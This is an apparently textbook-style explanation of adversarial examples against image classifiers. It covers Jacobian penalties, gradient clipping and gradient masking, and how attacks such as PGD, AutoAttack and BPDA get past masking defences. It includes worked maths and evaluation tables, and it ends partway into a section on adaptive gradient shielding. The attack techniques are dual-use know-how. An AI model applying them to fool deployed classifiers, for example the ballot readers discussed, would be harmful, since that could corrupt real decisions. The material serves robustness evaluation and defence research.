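# Jacobian regularisation and gradient clipping as defences against adversarial examples

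## Input sensitivity, attacks and gradient masking

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In image classification, the best-studied case, the attacker takes a photograph that a network labels correctly and shifts each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice, so that the network assigns the photograph to another class. Attackers usually use calculus to compute how the network's error would change if each pixel changed, then move every pixel in the direction that increases the error.

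Jacobian regularisation adds a term to the training objective that penalises the network's sensitivity to its input, so that a small change in the pixels produces only a small change in the outputs. Gradient clipping refers to two unrelated practices. One caps the gradients that update the network's weights during training, and the other caps the gradients that an attacker reads from the finished network. All of these defences aim to make the network harder to fool, but a defence can also leave it as easy to fool as before and only spoil the gradients that the usual attacks depend on. Researchers call this gradient masking. This section introduces the notation, standard attacks and symptoms needed to tell these outcomes apart.

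### Perturbation limits and the attacker's knowledge

An attack counts only if the change to the input is small, so an evaluation normally sets a limit, ε, on the size of the change and specifies how to measure it. Under an L-infinity limit, no single pixel value may change by more than ε. Under an L2 limit, the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the summed squares) may not exceed ε. L-infinity limits are usually written in 255ths because image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight levels. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, note that a change of fixed size in each of d pixel values has an L2 length proportional to √d. The same L-infinity limit therefore allows a larger L2 change in an image with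 more pixels. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of 4/255 in every value has an L2 length of about 6.1.

The norm limit is part of the threat model, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues define in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) as a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that nobody can falsify a robustness claim that lacks a threat model. They concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails under a small norm limit will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. Evaluations usually assume a white-box attacker, who knows the architecture, the weights and the defence. A black-box attacker can only query the model, or attack a substitute model and hope that the same inputs fool the target. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under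 a particular attack and limit, and the figure means little unless both are named.

### The Jacobian and the loss gradient

A classifier with K classes takes an input x, a list of d pixel values, and computes K class scores z₁, …, z_K, the logits. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs. When the outputs are the logits, the entry in row i and column k is ∂zᵢ/∂xₖ, the rate at which class score i changes with pixel value k. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, this logit Jacobian J has 10 rows and 3,072 columns.

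Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, and for classifiers the loss is normally cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class c:

L = −log p_c = −z_c + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Differentiate this with respect to logit i. The term −z_c contributes −1 when i is the true class and nothing otherwise, and the derivative of the log-sum is the softmax probability pᵢ. Write y for the vector with a 1 at the true class and 0 elsewhere, and the result is pᵢ − yᵢ. The chain rule carries it back to the pixels:

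∇ₓL = Jᵀ(p − y)

The loss gradient is the derivative of the training loss with respect to the input. Training uses the parameter gradient, which is the derivative of the same loss with respect to the weights. Papers often call either one "the gradient", which causes much of the confusion around clipping.

Of the formula's two factors, only J measures how sensitive the scores are to the pixels. The vector p − y measures how wrong or unsure the network is, and it shrinks to zero as the network grows confident in the right answer, regardless of J. As Croce and Hein (2020) show in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, multiplying every logit by a large constant leaves the network's decisions and its adversarial examples unchanged, but moves p towards y and shrinks the loss gradient. Once the true class leads by roughly a hundred logits,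 32-bit arithmetic rounds the other probabilities, and therefore the gradient, to zero. They tested a published CIFAR-10 defence on which the loss gradient was zero in almost every coordinate. A hundred steps of a standard gradient attack accomplished very little against it, but dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make the attack work much better.

Ordinary training can have a similar effect. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) trained an undefended ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs. Its loss gradient had a mean L2 norm of only 0.0001 on the training images, yet strong attacks at 8/255 fooled it every time. A network trained against a simple attack had a larger mean norm on training images, 0.0039, but kept 62.5% robust accuracy. A small loss gradient is therefore weak evidence of robustness by itself, particularly on images the network has already fitted.

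The choice between penalising logits and probabilities matters for the same reason. The Jacobian of the probabilities equals (diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, where J is the Jacobian of the logits and diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. The factor diag(p) − ppᵀ also goes to zero as the network becomes certain of one class, so greater confidence alone can reduce a Jacobian penalty on probabilities but not one on logits.

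### How much damage a small change can do

For a small change δ in the input, the loss rises by approximately the inner product ∇ₓL · δ. How large can an attacker make it? Write g for the loss gradient. Under an L-infinity limit each coordinate of δ can be set independently, so the best choice is to move every pixel by the full ε in the direction of the sign of its own derivative. Coordinate k then contributes ε|gₖ|, nothing cancels, and the total is

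max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of g · δ = ε Σₖ |gₖ| = ε‖g‖₁

Under an L2 limit, the best δ points along the loss gradient g, and the loss rises by ε‖g‖₂. This is a case of a lemma from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, which states that, to first order, an attack of size ε in some norm raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient. The dual of the Lp norm is the Lq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so L-infinity pairs with L1, and L2 pairs with itself.

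A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values. Suppose the loss gradient is only 0.001 in size at each of them. If an attack moves every value by ε = 4/255, about 0.0157, in the direction that increases the loss, the first-order rise in the loss is 0.0157 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 2.4. That would reduce a true-class probability of 0.95 to about 0.09. If the values move by the same amount but with random signs, the contributions mostly cancel and the loss typically changes by about 0.006, some 390 times less. This is why networks that tolerate heavy random noise can fail under an adversarial change too small to see.

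The example also explains why image size has worried theorists. Weights are usually initialised with variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs, so a neuron attached directly to d pixels has weights of typical size 1/√d. The sum of their absolute values grows as √d, and so does the largest change an attacker can cause in the neuron's input by altering every pixel by a fixed small amount. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that vulnerability grows at the same rate at the start of training for most standard feedforward architectures, and in their experiments this growth persisted after training unless they regularised strongly. They also found that average gradient norms closely tracked measured vulnerability. This is some of the better evidence for penalising gradients, although it comes from networks that nobody had reason to suspect of gradient masking.

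A penalty does not have to use the norm that matches the attack. The L1 norm of a gradient can be up to √d times its L2 norm, which is a factor of 388 in the example. The ratio is largest when the gradient is spread evenly over the pixels. Penalising one norm therefore constrains the other only loosely.

### Distance to the decision boundary

A rise in loss is not yet an error. The network errs when some wrong class j overtakes the true class, which happens when the logit margin mⱼ = z_c − zⱼ falls to zero. The gradient of this margin is row c of the Jacobian minus row j. By the dual-norm argument, a change of size ε can lower the margin by at most ε‖∇ₓmⱼ‖_q to first order, so the boundary with class j lies at a distance of about

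mⱼ(x) / ‖∇ₓmⱼ(x)‖_q

and the smallest of these values over all wrong classes estimates the distance to the nearest error. Take a margin of 4 logits whose gradient has an L1 norm of 150. The estimate is 0.027, or 6.8/255: an attack limited to 4/255 should fail and one limited to 8/255 should succeed.

The ratio of margin to slope is a better guide to robustness than either quantity alone. Dividing all the logits by ten shrinks both the Jacobian and the margins tenfold, leaving every decision boundary where it was. A Jacobian penalty therefore improves robustness only if it reduces the slopes by a larger factor than the margins. Cross-entropy discourages simple rescaling because it rewards large margins, but it does not rule out a partial rescaling.

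All of this holds only where the network is nearly linear between the input and the boundary. If a margin is flat at the input but drops sharply one pixel-level away, the gradient at the input is zero and the estimated distance is infinite, even though the boundary is very close. A guarantee requires a bound on the slope throughout the permitted region. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives the standard form: if no margin can change faster than Lⱼ per unit of distance, and mⱼ(x) exceeds Lⱼε for every wrong class, then no change of size ε alters the prediction. A Jacobian penalty acts on slopes at the training points, but the guarantee also depends on the slopes between them, and researchers have devised measures of how far the loss departs from a straight line over that gap.

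### The standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the loss as linear in the input. It computes the loss gradient once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. On a linear model, no other perturbation within the same L-infinity limit increases the loss more.

Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and returns to the permitted range whenever a step leaves it:

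xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ)))

Here α is the step size and Proj moves the result back into the range. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual version, which starts at a random point inside the range. When the limit uses another norm, this version replaces the sign with the steepest direction under that norm.

The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error, rather than the most damaging change within a fixed limit. It minimises a weighted sum of the size of the change and a difference of logits, so its gradient does not vanish when the softmax saturates.

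The boundary attack uses only the model's decisions, so manipulating gradients does not affect it. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original while keeping the image misclassified. This takes many queries; *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) ran the attack for 25,000 iterations. SPSA, another black-box attack, estimates a gradient from the model's outputs at randomly displaced inputs.

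Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a common minimum test for defences. It combines four attacks and has no parameters for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximises the cross-entropy loss, and the other maximises a ratio of logit differences that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled, so saturating the softmax this way doesn't weaken the attack. The third, FAB, searches for small input changes that cross the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and queries the model up to 5,000 times. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

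Researchers compare other defences with adversarial training, which applies an attack inside the training loop. At each step the trainer perturbs the inputs to raise the loss, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs. Formally, it seeks weights θ that minimise the average of max L(x + δ; θ) over the permitted δ, using PGD to approximate the maximum. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model of Madry and colleagues at an L-infinity limit of 0.031, about 8/255. The model's robust accuracy was 47%, far below its accuracy on clean images, but the attacks did not invalidate the claims Madry and colleagues had made.

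### Two practices called gradient clipping

Parameter-gradient clipping belongs to training. The most common form caps the norm. If g is now a parameter gradient and C the cap, the trainer replaces g with

g · min(1, C / ‖g‖₂)

A gradient of (3, 4) has norm 5, so clipping it to a maximum norm of C = 1 gives (0.6, 0.8), which is shorter but points the same way. Clipping each coordinate separately to the range from −1 to 1 would give (1, 1), which points in a different direction. Engineers clip gradients to stop a single bad batch from changing the weights too much. DP-SGD, a training method that protects the privacy of the training data, clips the gradient of each example separately and then adds random noise, so that no single record can influence the weights much.

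Test-time gradient clipping caps or alters the loss gradient that an attacker obtains from the finished model. It does not change the model's predictions, so the set of adversarial examples stays the same.

Why would anyone expect clipped training to affect robustness? There is a real connection, and the first layer shows it. Let that layer compute h = Wx + b, and let s be the derivative of the loss with respect to h, the signal that backpropagation delivers after passing through all the later layers. Then

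∂L/∂W = s xᵀ and ∂L/∂x = Wᵀs

The parameter gradient on the left and the loss gradient on the right both contain s. The parameter gradient has norm ‖s‖‖x‖, so if that norm is truly small at some image, s is small there too, and the loss gradient can be large only if W is large.

Clipping, however, shortens the step that the trainer takes and leaves the computed parameter gradient as large as it was. If s xᵀ has norm 50 and the cap is 1, the weights move as though the norm were 1, but clipping does not change s or the loss gradient Wᵀs at that image. The network computes both afresh on the next pass, with no cap on either. The cap also does not keep W small over a whole run. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a cap of 1, the weights can travel a distance of up to 5,000 in 50,000 steps. Clipping may still steer training towards a smoother or a rougher network, because it changes which examples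 dominate the updates. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does, and in which direction.

### Forms of gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients fail to lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist. The gradients may be tiny, noisy or point in the wrong direction, whether or not the defender intended this. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) extends this concern to CLEVER, a robustness score that uses gradients to estimate how large a change an attacker needs. The same masking that defeats an attack also inflates this score. In Gomes's picture, a robust model moves the boundary away from the image, whereas a masked model leaves the boundary in place and turns the gradient arrow that should point to it.

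Athalye and colleagues distinguish three forms of gradient masking, and attackers get around each one differently. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because the model contains a step with no useful derivative or is numerically unstable. For example, a defence may round pixel values to a few levels, and the rounding function has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. An attacker can keep the rounding in the forward pass and replace it with a smooth function, often the identity, when computing derivatives in the backward pass. Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time, and the attacker averages over many random draws because a single draw can be misleading. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very deep computations, such as when a defence runs its own optimisation loop on the input, and the attacker avoids them by searching over a different set of variables. Athalye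 and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness and found that seven relied on one of these effects. Their adapted attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other one in part.

The design of the defence forces the masking in those cases, but a network can also learn it. Gomes trained a network on FGSM examples at 16/255 and then tested it with FGSM. Its accuracy was 71% on clean images, 77% under attack at 8/255 and 88.5% under attack at 16/255, so the attack raised accuracy. PGD at 8/255 reduced it to zero. Along the gradient direction, the loss of such a model rises steeply very close to the image and then drops sharply, so a single long step lands in a region where the model is right again. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) notes that adding a little random noise during the attack is often enough to overcome such local masking.

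Test-time clipping masks gradients by design, whereas with Jacobian penalties and parameter-gradient clipping, masking is more likely to be learned during training. Both of these methods produce an ordinary differentiable network without step functions or randomness, but its loss surface can still curve sharply near the data, or it can become so confident that the softmax saturates. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied image classifiers for voting datasets and found that trained models often gave one of the two classes a probability of exactly 1. For two architectures, floating-point arithmetic then made the gradients zero during the attack. A modified version of AutoAttack's rescaling-proof loss overcame this problem.

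### Seven warning signs

Boenisch and colleagues collect seven properties that a model with usable gradients should have, drawn from Athalye and colleagues and from Carlini and colleagues. Violating any of them is a warning sign of gradient masking.

| With usable gradients | What a violation suggests |
|---|---|
| Iterative attacks succeed more often than one-step attacks | The iterative attack is stuck at a poor local optimum |
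| White-box attacks succeed more often than black-box attacks | Access to the model's gradients is misleading the attack |
| Gradient-based attacks succeed more often than gradient-free attacks | Adversarial examples exist where the gradient does not point |
| Unbounded attacks succeed every time | The attack is failing as a search, since it may replace the whole image |
| More iterations raise the success rate | Gradients are zero, or successive steps undo one another |
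| A larger perturbation limit raises the success rate | The gradient is informative only very close to the input, and longer steps overshoot |
| White-box attacks succeed more often than attacks transferred from a similar substitute model | The substitute's gradients reveal weaknesses that the model's own gradients hide |

Most of these signs rely on the fact that a stronger attacker can do everything a weaker one can. A white-box attacker can use any black-box attack, and a change within a limit of 4/255 is also within 8/255. Gomes points out that an unbounded attacker can turn every pixel the same mid-grey, which leaves nothing to classify. If the stronger attacker does worse, its search has failed, and the result does not measure the model's robustness. Athalye and colleagues list one further sign, which is that sampling 100,000 or more random points within the limit finds adversarial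 examples that a gradient attack missed.

A violation still needs careful interpretation. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) compared several test-time defences. Square Attack did better than AutoAttack against one of them, CAAA, and RayS, another gradient-free attack, did better than AutoAttack against SODEF. The paper concludes that both defences mask their gradients. That is the natural reading, but the Square Attack result is odd because the standard AutoAttack already includes Square Attack. Presumably the two runs differed in budget or set-up. A badly chosen step size can also cause a violation in a model that does not mask its gradients. Croce and Hein name the fixed step size as one of the main reasons why PGD overstates robustness.

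Passing these checks for gradient masking is much weaker evidence than failing them, because they only compare attacks with one another. Attacks that share a weakness will still rank in the expected order even if all of them are too weak. Gomes's CIFAR-10 measurements include two models with masked gradients that an evaluator relying on PGD could easily have mistaken for robust. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

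| Model | Clean | FGSM 8/255 | PGD 8/255 | PGD 16/255 | PGD unbounded | SPSA 8/255 | AutoAttack 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended WideResNet-28 | 93.0 | 28.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD training at 8/255 | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 39.0 | 27.5 |
| Clipped parameter gradients | 93.0 | 54.0 | 11.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 41.0 | 0.0 |
| Feature Scatter | 87.0 | 71.5 | 67.5 | 61.5 | 0.0 | 67.0 | 39.0 |

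On the model with clipped parameter gradients, most comparisons come out as expected. PGD beats FGSM, white-box PGD beats black-box SPSA, the unbounded attack always succeeds, and a larger limit helps. However, SPSA also beats the white-box FGSM, leaving 41% accuracy against 54%. Gomes expects every white-box attack to outdo SPSA when gradients are sound, but SPSA beats FGSM by a wider margin on the undefended network in the first row, and an evaluator might dismiss the result because a one-step attack is weak. The comparison between PGD and SPSA shows no problem, yet AutoAttack fools the model on every image, including the 11.5% that had survived PGD. Feature Scatter is a published variant of adversarial training. At 8/255 SPSA beats FGSM by 4.5 points and PGD by only half a point, and AutoAttack lowers accuracy by another 28 points. An evaluator who stopped at PGD and SPSA would have seen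 close agreement between two very different attacks, although both results greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

Gomes classed both models as masked partly by using his own sign of masking, a wide gap between accuracy under FGSM and under stronger attacks. Used alone, that sign would also flag an undefended ResNet-18 in the same experiments, which kept 43% accuracy under FGSM and none under PGD. The percentages move in steps of half a point, or a whole point for SPSA, which suggests a couple of hundred test images at most. The clipped model is a single network supplied by another researcher, so it shows that masking can occur alongside clipped training but doesn't establish that clipping causes it. The preprint also still contains drafting notes. Despite these limits, the checklist remains unreliable, because one masked model that looks sound under PGD is enough to show that looking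 sound doesn't rule out masking. Boenisch and colleagues also had privately trained models that broke several of the checklist's rules, yet an unbounded attack succeeded against them every time, as it should against a sound model.

Inspecting the loss surface more closely has the same difficulty. The 2024 paper on test-time defences also plotted its own models' loss over the plane spanned by the sign of the gradient and a direction at right angles to it, and found no point with a higher loss than the gradient direction reached. This is reassuring, but it covers only one plane in CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional input space.

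Athalye and colleagues warned that their signs of masking might not catch every case, and later work supports this. Tramèr and colleagues used well-known tools to circumvent thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had already been tested against attacks adapted to them. No single attack would have been enough for all thirteen. Croce and Hein found that researchers could misjudge the robustness of their defences even when they tried to follow the published guidelines. *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of the evaluation literature, still describes the diagnosis of masking as evolving and finds no single procedure that covers deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agentic systems.

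One successful attack proves that a model is vulnerable at a given input, but no finite number of failed attacks proves that it is robust there, because robustness means withstanding every possible change within the limit. The robust accuracy measured with any attack, including AutoAttack, is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. Only a certificate, such as Zhao's slope condition, gives a lower bound, and certificates tend to be so loose that they often fail to confirm robustness a model has.

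## Clipping the gradient that an attacker reads

In the purest form of test-time gradient clipping, a defender wraps a trained classifier in software that returns the usual predictions but clips, shrinks or zeroes the loss gradient when an attacker requests it. Because the predictions are unchanged, every adversarial example still fools the classifier. Any robustness the wrapper appears to add can only come from attacks failing to find those examples.

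A white-box attacker can ignore the wrapper, because anyone who has the weights can compute the true gradient. The wrapper stops only attackers who rely on someone else to supply the gradient. Such attackers are unusual, since public services normally return labels or scores. The wrapper mainly misleads evaluators, who may run a standard attack on the wrapped model and record a higher robust accuracy than the model would have against a competent attacker.

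### How clipping affects each attack

Norm clipping multiplies the whole gradient by one positive number, which leaves its direction and signs unchanged. FGSM and L-infinity PGD use only the signs, so they take the same steps with or without clipping. PGD under an L2 limit usually divides the gradient by its length before stepping, which cancels the clipping. Clipping slows only attacks that move by a fixed multiple of the raw gradient. With a multiplier of 0.1 and a gradient norm capped at 0.001, such an attack moves at most 0.0001 per step and 0.01 in a hundred steps, a fiftieth of the way to an L2 limit of 0.5. The attacker can remove this slowdown, which could be mistaken for robustness, by raising the multiplier. The Carlini-Wagner attack already does something similar by searching for the best weight between the two terms of its objective.

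Elementwise clipping caps each coordinate separately. It also keeps the signs, so FGSM and L-infinity PGD again lose nothing, but it can turn an L2 step. Clipping (3, 0.1) at 0.1 gives (0.1, 0.1), and the cosine of the angle between the two is

(3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1) / (3.002 × 0.1414) = 0.73

To first order, an L2 step of length ε along the clipped gradient raises the loss by 2.19ε, which is 73% of the maximum, 3.00ε, reached by a step along the true gradient g. Clipping alone can never make such a step lower the loss to first order, because each clipped coordinate keeps its original sign. With a very low cap, the clipped gradient becomes a constant times the sign of g, and its cosine with g is ‖g‖₁ / (√d ‖g‖₂). This cosine is about 0.80 if the coordinates of g follow a normal distribution centred on zero. It falls to about 0.018 if one of CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values carries nearly all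 of the gradient and the others are tiny but not zero.

If the gradient is set to zero, FGSM returns the image unchanged, because the sign of zero is zero, and PGD stays at its random starting point. Zeroing only the small coordinates can be just as effective, because a large L-infinity attack may consist entirely of small contributions. In the earlier example of a 224 by 224 image, a derivative of 0.001 at every pixel value was enough to ruin the prediction, and a threshold of 0.002 would set all of those derivatives to zero. The boundary attack and Square Attack do not use the gradient, so they succeed as often against the wrapped model as against the original.

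### A layer that scrambles the signs

Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Concealment*, proposed a defence that comes close to this pure case. They add a layer to a finished network, with no further training. In front of the network, the layer replaces each pixel value x with x + a·sin(wx), where a is 10⁻⁸ and w is 10²⁰. The pixel changes by at most 10⁻⁸, some 400,000 times less than one of the 255 steps between levels in an image file. The derivative of the layer, however, is

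1 + aw·cos(wx)

and aw is 10¹². The cosine is negative about as often as it is positive, so the layer multiplies each coordinate of the loss gradient by a huge number with an effectively random sign. An attack that follows these signs does little better than random noise.

Pei and colleagues tested the layer on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and measured the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack. For a ResNet-50 under PGD at 8/255, that share rose from 0.0% to 97.4%. Under FGSM at the same limit it rose from 31.8% to 95.2%, and under a Carlini-Wagner attack with only ten optimisation steps it rose from 0.2% to 95.1%. Accuracy on clean images was 77.9% without the layer and 78.6% with it. That difference is larger than the layer's tiny change to the pixels should cause, so the two evaluations probably differed in some other way.

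The results suggest gradient masking. PGD did worse than FGSM against the protected ResNet-50, although it is the stronger attack. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of an adversarially trained model with the added layer barely changed, from 90.3% to 90.2%, when the PGD perturbation limit rose from 2/255 to 10/255. Without the layer, the same model's accuracy fell from 85.9% to 55.2%. Pei and colleagues say the layer is meant to conceal the gradient, and they report no gradient-free attack and no attack that works around the layer.

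Athalye and colleagues had already published a suitable workaround, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which is the same backward-pass substitution that defeats rounding defences. Here the obvious substitute is the identity function, which differs from the layer by at most 10⁻⁸ and has a derivative of exactly 1. A substitute's gradient is generally slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. Keeping the real layer in the forward pass matters, because when Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both passes, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and useless against another. They also note that BPDA works on networks that are already differentiable, as this one is.

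A simpler test would build adversarial images on the plain ResNet-50 and feed them to the protected one. PGD at 8/255 made the plain network misclassify every image it had classified correctly. The protected network has the same weights and would receive almost identical pixels, so it would almost certainly make the same errors.

### Losing the gradient by accident

Ordinary training can also erase the signal, without any wrapper or special layer. Take a classifier with two classes and write m for its logit margin, the score of the true class minus the score of the wrong one. The cross-entropy gradient from the previous section then simplifies to

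∇ₓL = −∇ₓm / (1 + eᵐ)

The loss gradient points in exactly the direction that reduces the margin, but it carries a factor of about e⁻ᵐ. At a margin of 120, that factor is 7.7 × 10⁻⁵³. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. If raising some pixel value lowers the margin at a rate of 50, the loss derivative should be about 4 × 10⁻⁵¹. Rounding it to zero loses the positive sign, which FGSM needs to choose the direction of its step. The margin's own gradient, ∇ₓm, is still −50 at that pixel.

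Rounding can make the gradient point the wrong way well before it vanishes. The loss gradient Jᵀ(p − y) is a sum over the classes. The true class contributes (p_c − 1)∇ₓz_c, and each wrong class i contributes pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ. In 32-bit arithmetic, p_c rounds to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 17. If the software then subtracts 1, the true class drops out of the sum, while the wrong class stays in until the margin approaches 100. Suppose raising a pixel value increases the true-class logit at a rate of 3 and the wrong-class logit at a rate of 1. The attack should lower that pixel, but the rounded gradient contains only the wrong-class term, so the attack raises the pixel and increases the margin.

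*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) treats underflow and rounding errors of this kind as a fundamental reason why cross-entropy attacks overestimate robustness. One of the two main remedies is to rescale the logits before computing the loss. Dividing them by 100 reduces a margin of 120 to 1.2 and raises the factor to 0.23, which is large enough not to underflow. The MIFPE loss automatically sets a new scale factor for each input.

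The other remedy is to drop the softmax and attack the margin directly. The Carlini-Wagner loss, −z_c + max zᵢ over the wrong classes, does this and becomes positive exactly when the network errs. It uses only two logits at a time, which *Theoretical Analysis* suggests may weaken the attack, but in practice it has worked better than cross-entropy. Croce and Hein ran the same kind of PGD with different losses on 43 models trained to resist L-infinity attacks. Switching from cross-entropy to the Carlini-Wagner loss lowered the models' apparent robust accuracy from an average of 54.8% to 50.4%, even though most of them were not designed to hide their gradients.

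Neither remedy helps if the gradient of the margin is useless, as it is behind Pei and colleagues' layer. If the evaluator can identify the component responsible, they can use a substitute gradient for it. Gradient-free attacks don't require identifying the component, so evaluators run them even against defences whose gradients appear sound. However, these attacks need many queries and may miss adversarial examples that a good gradient would find.

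### An undefended ballot classifier

The voting study *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports a clear case of accidental masking. The task is to decide from a greyscale image of 40 by 50 pixels whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. The researchers trained several classifiers with no defence against attack. One training set contained only blank and filled bubbles, and the other added more than 400,000 artificial marks close to the border between the two.

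On the easier set, a ResNet-20 became so confident that its loss gradient was exactly zero at the first step of PGD for all 1,000 test bubbles. The researchers traced the zeros by hand through the last layer of the network. One of the border marks produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a margin of 97.8, so the wrong class should have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. A 32-bit float can represent this number, but only with reduced precision because it is below 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, and many fast implementations round such numbers to zero. The gradient for this mark was zero, while a similar-looking mark with a margin of 36.6 kept a usable gradient.

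The researchers then attacked both versions of the ResNet-20 with the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack, first using cross-entropy as the loss and then using the margin. They used the margin alone because AutoAttack's own rescaling-proof loss divides the margin by a difference that involves the third-largest logit, which a two-class network doesn't have. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent on 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles. At 255/255, the attack is allowed to replace the entire image.

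| Training set and attack loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bubbles only, cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Clear bubbles only, margin | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 92.1 | 50.0 | 0 |
| With border marks, cross-entropy | 16.8 | 30.4 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| With border marks, margin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An unlimited attack should always succeed, so the figures of 100% and 64.4% in the last column must result from failures of the attack. Changing the loss reduced both to zero. It also showed a difference between two networks that the cross-entropy results had obscured. The network trained with border marks had no robustness, even at 4/255, while the network trained on clear bubbles withstood the attack with the changed loss completely at 8/255 and almost completely at 16/255. Although the second network's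 gradients were masked, it may still have been fairly robust to small changes, partly because it had learned an easier task. It performed poorly on the border marks that a real tabulator would have to read.

Ordinary PGD left 16.6% robust accuracy in the network trained with border marks at every perturbation limit from 4/255 to 255/255. In a separate count, about 18% of the test bubbles had a zero gradient at the first step. PGD probably succeeded on every image it could change and left the rest untouched. A random start does not reliably solve this, because the gradient can be zero at the new point too.

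This account does not easily explain why FGSM with cross-entropy succeeded on every image at 255/255 against the network trained on clear bubbles, since FGSM should be unable to move an image with a zero gradient. The FGSM runs may have used a different numerical set-up. This discrepancy does not affect the comparison between the two losses, which used the same attack for both.

Even a modest overestimate could matter in this application. The researchers calculated that an attack that succeeds on only 10% of the bubbles it targets could shift the result of a close race by about 2.5 percentage points, if every ballot carried the altered bubble and many voters left that race blank. None of the networks came from a real voting machine, and printing and scanning weakened many of the attacks.

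### A robustness score misled by flat steps

Masking can also mislead CLEVER, a gradient-based robustness score intended to approximate a lower bound on the change an attacker needs. CLEVER measures the size of the gradient at random points around an image to estimate the steepest slope nearby. The steeper the slope, the closer the decision boundary could be, so a low estimate produces a high score.

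*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* gives a counterexample. Take any vulnerable network and put a staircase function in front of it:

h(x) = ceil(255x) / 255

The function rounds each pixel value up to the next of the 255 steps. An ordinary image file already stores its values on these steps, so the predictions for such images do not change. The function is flat between steps, and a random sample will almost surely land on a flat part, where the gradient is zero. CLEVER therefore treats the network as a constant function, which no attack could fool, even though the network is as vulnerable as before.

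CLEVER applies only to functions with a finite maximum slope, and a staircase has vertical jumps, so the note replaces each jump with a narrow, steep ramp. The slope is now finite, but a sample detects it only by landing on a ramp, and the designer can make the ramps as narrow as they like. For an image with 3,072 pixel values and a thousand samples, the ramps would have to occupy much less than one part in three million of each step for CLEVER to miss them all. Wider ramps would make the score erratic, because a single sample on a ramp would measure a very steep slope.

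This example is constructed, and the note does not measure how often CLEVER fails on networks that people train in practice. It does describe a more ordinary way for the same failure to happen, in which a network's units saturate until the computer rounds their gradients to zero, much as the softmax did in the ballot classifiers. An evaluator who knows about a staircase can remove it before computing the score, but one who sees only a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or its gradients have disappeared.

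### Adaptive gradient shielding

*Adaptive Gradient Shielding for Consistent Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Deep Learning* (Qassim, Reginal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces gradients in the parts of a network most sensitive to attack. The method's name suggests test-time clipping, but it works differently. The *International Journal of Technology* accepted the paper in May 2026.

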